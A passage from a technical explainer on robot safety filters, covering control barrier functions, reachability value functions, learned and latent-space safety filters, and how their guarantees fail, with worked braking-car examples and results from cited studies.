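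*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of filter on a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables. A trained adversary pushed the robot's body with forces of up to 50 newtons. Over 50 trials, the robot stayed safe 100% of the time with the gradual filter, 38% with the switching filter and 16% with no filter. Both filters relied on learned value functions, which contain errors, and an error does more harm if the filter waits until the last moment to act. The switching filter also made the robot jerk between two controllers, so the robot often made little progress. But the gradual filter used an adversary model with additional training, so acting gradually may not explain the whole difference.

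The same program can include a goal. In the adaptive cruise control of Ames and colleagues, keeping a safe distance is a hard constraint, while reaching the set speed is a soft one, which the program may violate with a penalty. If the car ahead is slower than the set speed, the controller drives below the set speed to keep a safe distance.

### When the filter has no good answer

*Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (Garg, Usevitch and colleagues, 2023) addresses practical problems with barrier filters, including limited actuators, disturbances, delayed effects of the action and the time between decisions. Any of these problems can make the braking car's filter fail.

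The simplest mistake is to use the constraint itself as the barrier function. With h = x, the rate of change of h is −v, which does not contain the action because braking affects the distance only by changing the speed. The function h = x therefore has relative degree two, meaning that the action first appears in its second derivative. With α(h) = h, the barrier condition becomes v ≤ x. At 20 m/s and 30 m from the wall, the condition holds, so the filter allows full acceleration even though a crash is already certain. At the same speed and 19 m from the wall, the condition fails, and no action can make it hold.

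High-order barrier functions apply the condition twice. The engineer defines h₁ = ḣ + γ₁h, which for the car is γ₁x − v, and uses h₁ as the barrier function. The action now appears in the condition, but the brakes may be too weak to satisfy it. Staying on the edge of the new set, where v = γ₁x, requires braking at γ₁v. With brakes of 5 m/s² and speeds up to 20 m/s, γ₁ can be at most 0.25 per second. At 20 m/s, the car then has to stay at least 80 m from the wall, twice its stopping distance.

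An ordinary barrier function can also fail when the actuators are weak. Suppose the engineer uses h = x − v²/16, which would be right for brakes of 8 m/s². The filter then requires braking of 8(1 − h/v). At 20 m/s and 40 m from the wall, the car needs full braking, but the filter requires only 2 m/s². If the car is still moving at 20 m/s when it is less than 32.5 m from the wall, the required braking exceeds the car's limit of 5 m/s² and the program has no solution. Braking fully at that point would not prevent a crash, so the engineer has to check in advance that the program has a solution for every state in the set.

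For linear systems with linear safety functions, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) does this check with linear programs. The method can certify a whole region of states, and it identifies conflicts that no choice of the final gain (the constant in the last barrier condition) can remove. The examples include the double integrator, which has the same dynamics as the braking car.

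Several safety requirements produce several inequalities, as *Steering with Contingencies* (2026) notes, and these can conflict even if each has a solution on its own. If an obstacle ahead requires the car to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and a truck close behind requires it to brake at 2 m/s² or less, the program has no solution. Together, the two functions do not describe a controlled invariant set, so the engineer needs a new function that accounts for both the obstacle and the truck.

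Computers also act at intervals, so the filter enforces the barrier condition only at the instant of each check. Suppose γ = 20 per second and the car is 40.5 m from the wall at 20 m/s, so h = 0.5 m. The filter requires braking of only 2.5 m/s². If the car holds that action for a tenth of a second, h falls to −0.49 m, and the car will hit the wall at about 2 m/s even if it brakes fully from then on. With γ = 1, the filter would require 4.9 m/s², and h would fall only to 0.45 m.

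A discrete-time barrier condition avoids this error by constraining h at the next decision, for example by requiring it to be at least 90% of its current value. However, the next value of h is generally not linear in the action, so the filter may have to solve a harder problem than a quadratic program. The state could also leave the set briefly between decisions.

### When the model is wrong

If the state leaves the set, h becomes negative and the barrier condition requires it to rise, so the filter steers the system back. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbance can push the state only into a somewhat larger set, which is itself invariant. This works if the larger set contains no failures and the actuators have some strength in reserve. The car has no reserve, and the condition requires more than 5 m/s² as soon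 as h is negative. Oh and colleagues point out that, in general, no controller can guarantee safety outside the maximal safe set, so a guarantee of returning to it has little value.

The engineer can instead require the condition to hold under the worst disturbance. If the brakes may lose up to 1 m/s², the car must brake at 5(1 − h/v) + 1. At h = 0 that is 6 m/s², which the brakes cannot deliver, so the engineer must also change h. With h = x − v²/8, the robustly safe set from the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation, the requirement is 4(1 − h/v) + 1, which is exactly 5 m/s² at the edge.

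A filter can also keep a system safe but stop it from doing its job. Suppose a robot drives straight at a round pillar with its goal on the other side. Steering around the pillar would differ more from the learner's proposed action than slowing down, so the filter slows the robot until it stops in front of the pillar and stays there. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points, along with filtered systems that circle forever or drift away without limit. These failures occur because the filter picks the best action for the present moment and does not plan.

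### Designing a barrier function by hand

For simple systems, an engineer can often find a barrier function by choosing an emergency manoeuvre and working out where it succeeds. The function x − v²/(2a) comes from full braking. Oh and colleagues do the same for an inverted pendulum that fails if it tilts more than 60 degrees from upright. Its motor can accelerate it at up to 10 rad/s². At 60 degrees, gravity takes up 8.66 of this and the worst disturbance another 0.5, which leaves 0.84 rad/s² for braking. Their function

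h = cos θ − 1/2 − 0.516ω²,

where θ is the tilt and ω the angular speed, is just strict enough for this worst angle.

The function is valid but very cautious, because the motor can brake much harder when the pendulum is nearly upright. The function limits the pendulum to 0.98 rad/s as it passes the upright position, but adding up the available braking over the whole swing shows that the motor could stop it in time from about 3.0 rad/s.

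Oh and colleagues also tested a quadratic barrier function from earlier work that had assumed no limits on the motor. The function is not a valid barrier function under the motor's real limits, yet the pendulum stayed safe in all 20 of their worst-case test runs. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that a barrier function is valid.

### Searching with sums of squares

If the dynamics are polynomial, a computer can search for h by treating it as a polynomial with unknown coefficients. The barrier condition then requires another polynomial to be nonnegative throughout the set. This is hard to check directly, but any polynomial that is a sum of squares is nonnegative everywhere. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² cannot be negative because it equals (x − y)² + y². The computer can look for such a decomposition by solving a semidefinite program, a convex problem in which the unknown is a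 matrix with no negative eigenvalues.

*Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates* uses sums of squares to find two safe regions for a small example with two state variables and no inputs, both with quadratic functions. The first region comes from a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that must fall everywhere in the region. The second comes from a barrier function, which only has to keep the state inside. The formulas give areas of about 2.6 and 4.3, so the barrier function's region is about 65% larger.

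The matrix grows quickly with the number of state variables. A polynomial of degree 8 needs one row for every product of variables up to degree 4, which is 35 rows for 3 variables, 1,001 for 10 and 10,626 for 20. The matrix is symmetric, and with 20 variables it has about 56 million distinct entries. For a fixed degree, it grows more slowly than a grid, which grows exponentially, but its size still limits the method to fairly small systems. A low degree keeps the matrix smaller but may give a poor approximation of the safe set.

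When a system has control inputs, the computer may have to find the barrier function h and a controller together. This problem is not convex because their unknown coefficients multiply each other. Programs usually alternate between fixing one and solving for the other, but this may stop at a poor answer. A failed search also does not prove that no barrier function exists, because some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares.

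### Value functions as barrier functions

In principle, the safety value function V from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the best possible barrier function. Oh and colleagues give an argument for this in discrete time. The optimal safe action keeps V from falling under any disturbance, so in the safe set it satisfies every barrier condition that allows V to fall. V is therefore a barrier function for the maximal safe set, and a filter based on it always has a solution. The car's filter is an example, since x − v²/(2a) is the car's safety value function.

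In continuous time, *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) combines the two methods by adding the permitted rate of decrease to the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. The solution, a control barrier-value function, recovers the maximal safe set under bounded disturbances. Value functions often have kinks, but the standard definition of a barrier function requires h to be smooth. Hirsch, Fisac and Herbert address this in their 2026 paper on viscosity CBFs by extending the definition to functions that satisfy the condition in the viscosity sense.

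These results do not make V easier to compute. When a robot has too many state variables for a grid, the remaining options are to train a neural network to represent the barrier function or to define the function through a simulation that the robot runs as it moves.

### Filters around a learner

In 2019 Richard Cheng and colleagues published an early design that put a barrier filter between a reinforcement learning agent and the system it controlled. They assumed an approximate model and a known barrier function, and used a Gaussian process to estimate what the model left out. Emam and colleagues later used the same components in a robust barrier filter, which requires the barrier condition to hold for every disturbance within the learned bounds. They also made the filter differentiable so that training could account for its corrections.

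*Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates* shows how the Gaussian process enters the condition. The filter requires

L_f h + L_g h · u + ∇h · m − k|∇h|σ ≥ −γh,

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the unmodelled part of the dynamics, and k = 2 gives about 95% confidence. As data reduce σ, more states satisfy the condition and the safe region can grow.

Finding the largest region over all possible functions h was intractable, so the method fixed the shape of h and adjusted a single number that limits vertical speed. In simulation, a quadrotor weighed 1.4 times as much as its model assumed and flew in an unknown wind. It had to stay inside an ellipsoid 0.8 m wide and 1.2 m high. During learning, the maximum vertical speed the barrier function allowed at the centre rose from 0.4 m/s to 1.3 m/s, and the quadrotor never left the certified region.

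These methods need a barrier function and at least part of a model from the start. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) describes a controller that learns both from experience, using a laser sensor to label nearby states as safe or unsafe. The controller samples many sequences of 25 or 40 actions, rather than correcting one action at a time. It predicts the results of each sequence with several neural networks and replaces the unsafe part of any sequence that violates the barrier condition. It then carries out the first action of the best sequence.

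The condition requires the expected value of h after each 0.02-second step to be at least 95% of its current value. The controller subtracts a margin for the predicted randomness of the next state. An action can still violate the condition if the model is wrong, and Kaypak and colleagues prove how much spare margin the action needs to compensate for a given model error. If five searches in a row find no permitted sequence, the controller ignores the reward and looks for the actions that best satisfy the condition. This happened in early training but not in the final tests.

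After 500 training episodes, the method's policies were safe in every test episode on two simulated tasks with three vehicle models each. A similar planner that used a learned safety classifier instead of the barrier function was also fully safe in five of the six combinations of task and vehicle. In the sixth, it was safe in only 89.5% of episodes, so the barrier condition probably helped in that case.

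The proved guarantee is much weaker than these results. Kaypak and colleagues calculated upper bounds on the probability of leaving the safe set during one episode of 1,000 steps. A bound from earlier work stayed close to 1, so it gave almost no information. Their own bound was close to 0 over the next 25 steps, or half a second, but it rose near obstacles when it covered the next 40 or 50 steps.

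Yun and colleagues get a stronger guarantee by assuming the dynamics are known exactly. Their method uses a backup barrier function, which needs only a small safe set that an engineer can verify and a backup policy that tries to reach it. For an aircraft, the small set could be states close to steady flight. In each state, the method simulates the backup policy for a fixed time. It then sets h to the lower of two values, the smallest safety margin along the simulated path and the margin by which the path ends inside the small set. For the car, simulating full braking until it stops gives a smallest distance of x − v²/(2a), so the simulation gives the exact barrier function without anyone having to derive a formula for it.

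The computer also calculates how a small change in the current state would shift each point on the simulated path. This makes the condition at every point linear in the current action, so the filter is still a quadratic program. The backup action always satisfies the exact conditions, so a solution exists even with limited actuators. The relative degree of the original constraint no longer matters, because the simulation already includes the delayed effects of the action.

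A poor backup policy makes the safe set small but not unsafe, so Yun and colleagues can train the policy by reinforcement learning without verifying it. With a longer simulation time, the resulting set for a vehicle model with three state variables covered 98% of the maximal safe set in the cross-section they compared.

Their harder test was a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. It had to follow a vertical loop without crossing a 3 m ceiling, although the loop rose half a metre above it. They trained each method 10 times and tested each result in 1,000 episodes. Their method was safe in every episode, with a typical position error of 0.59 m. With a hand-designed backup policy, it was equally safe but had an error of 1.34 m.

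A filter with a high-order barrier function was also safe in every episode, but its error was 3.71 m. Yun and colleagues explain that thrust affects the ceiling constraint sooner than rotation does, so the high-order condition acts only on thrust. The filter therefore could not keep the quadrotor below the ceiling by rotating it, even though rotation is a large part of how a quadrotor manoeuvres.

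The quadratic program had four unknowns and 110 inequalities, most of them from points on the simulated path. Adding two walls raised the number of inequalities to 312, but computing time per decision rose only from 0.62 to 0.82 milliseconds on a graphics processor. The computation needed to find the path's sensitivity grows with the cube of the number of state variables, far more slowly than the size of a grid.

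The guarantee holds only if the simulation matches the real system.

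## Learning the safe set with neural networks

A grid cannot store the safety value function V for a robot with 12 state variables, but a neural network may be able to approximate it. The network maps each state to a number, and training adjusts its weights until these numbers fit a rule that V must satisfy. Reinforcement learning already trains networks this way to predict returns, and the main change needed to predict safety is to replace the sum of rewards with the minimum of the safety margins.

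### An equation with too many solutions

If l(s) is the margin to failure in state s, and s′ is the next state, the safety value function satisfies

V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of V(s′) }.

Researchers call this kind of rule a Bellman equation. A learning algorithm computes the right-hand side with the current network, then moves the network's output for s towards the result. If the dynamics are unknown, the network can take both s and a as inputs and estimate Q(s, a), the lowest margin if the agent takes action a now and acts optimally afterwards. The algorithm can then compare actions without predicting s′.

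Many wrong functions also satisfy the equation. For example, if the braking car's margin l(s) is never below −50 m, the constant function V = −100 satisfies it, because the minimum of l(s) and −100 is always −100. A network could therefore reach zero training error while marking every state unsafe. Grid solvers avoid this by starting from V = l and working down to the correct value, but a network starts from random weights.

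In ordinary reinforcement learning, the discount factor γ guarantees a unique solution. If two guesses at the value function differ by at most e, they differ by at most γe after an update, so repeated updates bring all guesses together. Such an update is called a contraction. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, used a discounted equation that gives safety the same property:

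V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), max over a of V(s′) }.

Here γ acts as the probability that the run continues for another step. With γ = 0.99, the gap between two guesses shrinks by at least half every 69 updates. The researchers checked the method's results against known solutions and learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. That is three times the largest number that Ganai and colleagues found in applications of the standard method.

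### How discounting hides distant failures

The discounted equation has a unique solution, but its solution differs from the true V. Suppose failure is certain in k steps whatever the agent does, and the margin is 1 before the failure and −1 from then on. In the failure state V = −1. One step earlier, V = (1 − γ) − γ = 1 − 2γ, and continuing backwards gives

V = 1 − 2γᵏ.

The correct value is −1 for every k, but this formula becomes positive once γᵏ is below 1/2. With γ = 0.9, even a perfectly trained network labels states seven or more steps from certain failure as safe. With γ = 0.99, the error begins at 69 steps. At ten decisions per second, 69 steps take 6.9 seconds, which is longer than the braking car needs to stop from 20 m/s. At 100 decisions per second, they take 0.69 seconds.

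The relative size of the margins before and after failure also matters. If the margin is 10 before the failure and −1 after it, a discount factor of 0.99 hides failures ten or more steps away. If the margin is 1 before and −25 after, the same discount factor hides only failures at least 325 steps away. An engineer can therefore reduce the error by making the margin after failure more negative relative to the margin before it.

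Discounting can only raise V, so it produces an outer approximation of the safe set, which may include unsafe states. Moving γ towards 1 during training shrinks this error but weakens the contraction. With γ = 0.999, halving the distance to the fixed point can take 693 updates.

For tasks with a goal, discounting is conservative. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers the states from which an agent can reach a target without failing on the way. The set given by its discounted equation always lies inside the true set and approaches it as γ approaches 1. An engineer who already knows a small safe set, such as the states in which the car stands still, could use it as the target and get an inner approximation of the maximal safe set.

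### Discounting without changing the sign

In July 2026 El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, proposed multiplying future margins by the discount factor instead of averaging them with the present one. For safety in discrete time, this gives

V(s) = min{ l(s), γ max over a of V(s′) }.

Multiplying a value by a positive number doesn't change its sign. In the chain above, V is now −γᵏ, which is negative no matter how far away the failure is. The update is still a contraction, so the solution is unique.

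However, the values shrink toward zero as failure gets further away. With γ = 0.9, a state 100 steps from certain failure has a value of about −0.00003. A state from which the agent can stay safe forever has a value of exactly zero, because discounting shrinks distant margins toward zero. The network therefore has to distinguish zero from tiny negative numbers. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that small fitting errors can then change whether a state is labeled safe.

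El-Hajj and colleagues tested their method on two systems with known dynamics. The first has the same two state variables as the braking car, but its task was to reach a target, which it can do from every state, so there was no edge to learn. The second was a car with three state variables that had to avoid a circular region, and there the learned edge closely matched a grid solution. They prove that the process converges when each update is exact, but leave open whether it still converges when a network has to fit the result of each update.

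### Looking further ahead

One-step updates also spread information slowly. A failure first changes the estimate for the state just before it, then for the state before that, and each step relies on a network estimate that may be wrong. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) uses longer stretches of recorded experience. Its algorithm picks a random number of steps n and uses the lowest margin recorded over those steps as the training target. With probability δⁿ, the target also takes into account the network's estimate for the state at the end of the stretch. Stretches average 1/(1 − λ) steps, or 100 steps for λ = 0.99.

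If λ and δ are both 0.99, each update at least halves the gap between two guesses. In the chain above, the first wrong label then appears 167 steps from failure instead of 69. The error disappears as λ approaches 1, even if δ stays below 1, so there is no longer a tradeoff between accuracy and keeping the update a contraction.

The method evaluates a given policy and does not search for the safest one, so its set contains only the states from which that policy stays safe. This set may be much smaller than the maximal safe set.

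Chen and colleagues tested it on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom. They trained networks in simulation to predict whether the robot, controlled by a walking policy, would lose its balance or, in some tests, collide with an obstacle. They also applied the networks to data from a real robot that people pushed or threw balls at. The table shows how often each method labelled a state as safe when a failure followed.

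| Test | One-step discounted updates | λ-Reachability |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 49.3% | 0.2% |
| Simulation, rough ground | 59.7% | 6.5% |
| Simulation, moving obstacles | 60.5% | 6.1% |
| Real robot, pushes | 45.2% | 20.3% |
| Real robot, thrown balls | 72.2% | 30.5% |

The improvement is large, but on the real robot the network still missed between a fifth and a third of the dangerous states. In the pushing test, a much shorter average look-ahead of two steps gave a slightly lower miss rate of 18.8%. Chen and colleagues suggest that long predictions learned in simulation are less reliable with noisy sensors.

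### Training on the differential equation

DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced in 2021, trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation directly. It requires a model of the dynamics but no recorded runs. At randomly chosen states and times, the program calculates the slopes of the network's output and inserts them into the equation. The residual is the difference between the equation's two sides, which is zero for the exact solution. Training reduces the average size of the residual while making V equal l at the final time.

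For example, suppose the network for the braking car currently outputs V = x − v²/12.5, which overestimates how hard the car can brake. Under full braking, V should stay constant, but it changes at a rate of −v + 0.8v = −0.2v. At 20 m/s the residual is −4, so training adjusts the weights to make V fall more steeply with speed.

A small residual everywhere would guarantee a small error in V. If the rate of change of the car's V were never wrong by more than 0.1 m/s, the error could build up to at most 0.4 m over a four-second horizon. But training only makes the residual small on average at the sampled points, and a large residual in a thin strip along the edge of the safe set barely changes that average.

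### Using the safety value to train a policy

Reachability-constrained reinforcement learning trains a policy for the task alongside a network that estimates the safety value. In states that the network classifies as safe, the policy maximizes return while keeping the safety value from becoming negative. This constraint applies to each state, whereas a limit on expected cost applies to an average over runs. Wang and Zhang describe RESPO, a related method for systems with random dynamics, which estimates the probability of a future violation instead of a safety margin.

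Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, train a car to swerve around obstacles on slippery roads. The car can fail by hitting the obstacle or by losing stability, so they combine two measures of danger, h₁ and h₂, into one:

h = (1/κ) log(e^(κh₁) + e^(κh₂)).

This smooth version of the larger of the two exceeds it by at most 0.69/κ, so any error from smoothing is on the cautious side. They learn a safety value from recordings of extreme driving in real vehicles, then use it as a cost when training the policy. In simulation and real-vehicle tests, their method reached the goal more often and kept larger safety margins than the comparison methods.

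*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) combines the task and safety in a single value function. Its update caps the expected future return at the current policy's safety value. Once a state's value reaches the cap, the agent can raise it only by becoming safer. The engineer has to put the return and the safety value on similar scales. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the return approaches 100, so a safety value of 10 would usually cap it and give the agent little reason to pursue its task.

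Rao and colleagues prove convergence for systems with finitely many states, with the safety value learned faster than the task value. In experiments with neural networks on continuous control tasks, they find almost no safety violations after training.

### Neural barrier functions

A network can also learn a barrier function h directly. Training penalizes the network for giving a failure state a positive value, for giving a state known to be safe a negative value, and for violating the barrier condition. Chen and colleagues point out that the condition must hold throughout a continuous set of states, but training usually enforces it only at sampled states.

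Oh and colleagues use a learned safety value as the barrier function in their gradual filter, which kept a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables safe in all 50 trials. They train three networks: a critic that estimates the safety value after a given action and disturbance, a controller that picks actions to raise that estimate, and an adversary that picks disturbances to lower it. The adversary receives the action as an input and learns faster than the controller, so it stays close to its best response to the controller.

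The filter may later choose actions that this controller never would, and the adversary may respond badly to them. Oh and colleagues therefore train the adversary again, against controllers saved from several training runs. During operation, the filter uses the adversary's disturbance because searching through all possible disturbances would be too slow.

This shortcut weakens the guarantee because the adversary may not have found the worst disturbance. Suppose a 50-newton push to the left lowers the robot's margin by 2 cm, a 50-newton push to the right lowers it by 3 cm, and weaker pushes do less harm. If the adversary has learned to push left, any small change weakens its attack, so training can stop there. Oh and colleagues' theorem covers only disturbance policies whose network weights are close to the adversary's. They also tested the robot against this same adversary, so the 100% safety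 rate does not show how the filter would perform against a stronger one. For an inverted pendulum with two state variables, they could compare the learned safe set with a grid solution, and the learned set covered nearly all of the maximal set.

In *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026) learn a barrier function B that bounds the probability of failure. B is never negative, is at most η at the start and is at least ν in every failure state. Its expected value rises by at most c per step. The probability of failure within T steps is then at most (η + cT)/ν. For example, if η = 0.05, ν = 1 and c = 0.0001, the probability of failure within 1,000 steps is at most 15%.

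The policy is a neural network, but B is a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions centred on recorded states. The algorithm estimates the expected change in B from data, with an error bound that shrinks as more data arrive. If an action would make B too high, the algorithm uses a simple local model of the dynamics to replace it with the closest acceptable action.

| Simulated task | State variables | Violations during training | Stated minimum probability of safety |
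|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2 | 342 | 57.2% |
| Pendulum | 3 | 4,211 | 64.3% |
| Pendulum on a cart | 4 | 24 | 97.2% |
| Hopper | 11 | 5,250 | 95.8% |
| Walker | 17 | 7,289 | 91.5% |
| Ant | 27 | 105,113 | 72.9% |
| Humanoid | 376 | 923 | 87.2% |

After training, the policies had no violations in tests on the five tasks with four or more state variables. That is much better than the stated minimum, but the method does not keep the agent safe while it learns.

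The table's probabilities are also not guaranteed, unless the published formula for the constant c is a misprint. The constant must be large enough for every state, assuming the agent takes a good action there, so it should be found by taking the smallest value over actions in each state, then the largest of those values over all states. Majumdar and colleagues' formula instead takes the largest value over actions in each state, then the smallest of those over all states, which can be too low.

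### Learning from a fixed dataset

Learning from recorded runs avoids the danger of exploration, but the agent can't test actions that are missing from the data, so the network has to estimate their values. This is a serious problem because the safety equation takes the maximum over actions, which tends to select actions whose values the network overestimates.

In November 2026, Wang and Zhang presented a method that applies Bertsekas's iteration to a fixed dataset. In each round, a network learns to recognize the states from which the agent can stay safe for one more step. A recorded transition counts as a positive example if it involves no violation and ends in the previous round's set. These labels are always 0 or 1, so they do not shrink with distance as discounted values do.

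In the exact iteration, a state stays in the set if at least one action is safe. The learned version keeps a state if the network estimates that at least 10% of the actions in the data would be safe there. At the edge of the braking car's safe set, only full braking is safe. If the recorded drivers rarely brake fully, the method removes states there even though they are safe.

The method never restores a state it removes by mistake, and the mistake can cause it to remove other states that lead there. To limit these errors, it always keeps a state from which the recorded run continued without a violation for as many steps as the current round requires. Wang and Zhang prove that each learned set lies inside the corresponding set of the exact iteration if the dynamics are deterministic and the estimation errors are small enough.

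They tested the method on a car with three state variables and a round obstacle, using 200,000 recorded transitions. Compared with a grid solution, the method labelled 0.42% of unsafe states as safe and 0.62% of safe states as unsafe. The method of El-Hajj and colleagues, which had access to the true dynamics, had corresponding error rates of 0.21% and 0.91% but took about 65 times as long to train. FISOR, an earlier offline method, labelled almost no unsafe states as safe but labelled 5.5% of safe states as unsafe. It uses discounted updates, which on their own would make the safe set too large, so other parts of the method must have outweighed this effect.

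Wang and Zhang also tested policies on 17 simulated robotics and driving tasks. When a proposed action failed a check by a second pair of networks, the controller instead chose the action with the lowest predicted cost from ten candidates. Average costs stayed within the limit on every task, at about 4% of the limit for robotics and 3% for driving. Violations were therefore rare but still occurred, and the ten candidates could all be unsafe.

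### How approximation errors cause failures

A network's errors, like those of any approximation, matter most at the edge of the safe set. A network also gives an answer in states unlike any in its training data, and its output doesn't show that it is extrapolating. For example, a network might learn the correct stopping distances up to 20 m/s and extend them in a straight line beyond that. At 25 m/s it predicts 60 m, but the car needs 62.5 m, so a car that starts braking 60 m from the wall hits it at 5 m/s.

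If an engineer knew that the network never overestimated V by more than 2 m, the controller could take over at V = 2 m instead of V = 0, but such a bound is hard to find.

### Proving that a network is correct

The goal of formal verification is to prove that the safety conditions hold in every state of a region. Many networks consist of units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit is therefore either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off units the network is a linear function, which is relatively easy to check. But two layers of 64 units have 2¹²⁸ conceivable patterns. Most never occur, but the verifier has to rule them out or group them together.

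One way to group them is to use interval methods again, calculating bounds for a whole box of states at once. An example is h(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 1) for x between 0 and 2, where relu(x) is the output of one unit. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so h lies between −1 and 2. These bounds don't prove that h is nonnegative, but splitting the box at x = 1 does, because it gives a lower bound of 0 on each half.

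The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so verification also suffers from the curse of dimensionality. A verifier can save work by checking the barrier condition only near the edge of the set, but the edge of a twelve-dimensional set still has eleven dimensions. Larger networks can represent V more accurately, but they are harder to verify.

Verification also needs a mathematical description of the dynamics. Oh and colleagues treat their simulator as a black box that returns the next state but not the equations used to compute it, so this kind of proof is not available for their four-legged robot. They suggest checking a learned filter with statistical calibration and simulated runs.

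### Testing with random samples

In a statistical test, the engineer picks random states that the network labels as safe, runs the safety policy from each, and counts the failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent samples is (1 − p)ᴺ. This chance is about 0.1% for N = 10,000 and p = 0.07%, so 10,000 runs without a failure show with 99.9% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.07%, whatever the number of state variables. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 6.9 million runs. At the same confidence, the 50 safe trials of the four-legged robot show only that its failure rate is below about 13%, or below 6% at 95% confidence.

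If some runs fail, the engineer can raise the takeover level. Suppose some of 10,000 random states lead to failure, and the highest learned value among those failures is 1.5. If the controller takes over at V = 1.5, the same calculation gives 99.9% confidence that at most 0.07% of all states drawn this way both lie above that level and lead to failure. But if only a tenth of the states lie above it, up to 0.7% of those could lead to failure.

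A controller can also test a proposed action just before taking it. It simulates the action followed by the safety policy, with the learned adversary supplying the disturbances, and rejects the action if the simulation ends in failure. This checks safety from the robot's current state, but only against that adversary and for the length of the simulation.

Random tests bound the failure rate only for the distribution of states and disturbances that the engineer sampled. Suppose 1% of the 10,000 samples lie close to the edge of the safe set. If none of those 100 runs fails, the engineer can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that the failure rate near the edge is below about 7%. A policy that gains reward by braking late may spend much of its time in those states. Further training also changes which states the policy visits, so the engineer has to repeat the test.

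## When the safety constraint itself must be inferred

The methods so far assume that an engineer can measure the state and write down which states are failures. Both are easy for the braking car. But a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets may have only camera images. Nobody has a formula that identifies a spill from the pixels, or equations for how a soft bag and its contents move. Engineers can instead learn the state, its dynamics and the constraint from data, then compute a safety value function from all three.

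### Building a filter from camera images

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, build what they call a latent safety filter in three steps:

1. They train a world model on recorded images and actions. One part, the encoder, compresses each image into a latent state z, a list of numbers (544 of them in one test). Another part predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action.
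2. They label recorded images as safe or failed and train a classifier l(z) on the latent states. The training penalty is max(0, δ − l) for a safe image and max(0, δ + l) for a failure, which pushes l above δ in safe states and below −δ in failures.
3. They use l as the margin function and learn V with the discounted safety Bellman equation. The practice runs take place inside the world model, so the robot doesn't have to spill anything else. In one test, each run started from a recorded image and lasted only 25 steps, to stop the predictions drifting too far from the data.

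During operation, the world model predicts the latent state that would follow the proposed action. If V at that state is at or below a small threshold, the safety policy takes over.

The world model can predict spills only if its training data include some. This is acceptable for sweets, but not for injuries.

One test shows why the classifier alone is not enough. A simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. The arm was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks, so requiring a minimum distance from them would have been the wrong constraint. In one recorded run, V was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen.

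Over 50 runs, a red block fell in 20% of runs with the filter and 36% without it, and successful lifts rose from 64% to 80% with the filter. A filter based on the estimated risk of a violation did worse. At one threshold, a block fell in 28% of runs. A stricter threshold reduced this to 22%, but the arm left the task unfinished in 70% of runs.

For the bag of sweets, Nakamura and colleagues used 1,300 recorded runs, including 150 demonstrations with spills, and labelled the images by hand. A policy trained on careless demonstrations spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four, only one sweet fell out. The filter also worked with bags of other colours and a new tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer. They suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the original, but the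 world model could not predict how they would move.

A new constraint normally requires a new value function. *AnySafe* (2025) removes this need by training one filter that takes an image of what to avoid as input. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) does the same with constraints stated in words.

### Wrong labels, wrong dynamics and unfamiliar images

Suppose some sweets roll behind the bag, out of the camera's view, and a person labels the image as safe. The classifier then learns to classify hidden spills as safe, and the mistake carries over to V. Since the safety policy maximizes V, it could learn to hide spills. A detector of unfamiliar inputs can't catch this error, because the images look like the training data.

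Such detectors are designed to detect images and actions unlike those in the training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example in which the training data never showed a car entering a forbidden region. When they simulated the car driving into it, the world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place.

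Their detector consists of several networks that predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. To treat a transition as a failure when the networks' disagreement u exceeds a threshold ε, the filter uses the margin min{l(z), κ(ε − u)}, where κ is a positive constant. V therefore also becomes negative in states from which the robot cannot avoid unfamiliar situations. They choose ε so that most transitions in familiar recordings pass.

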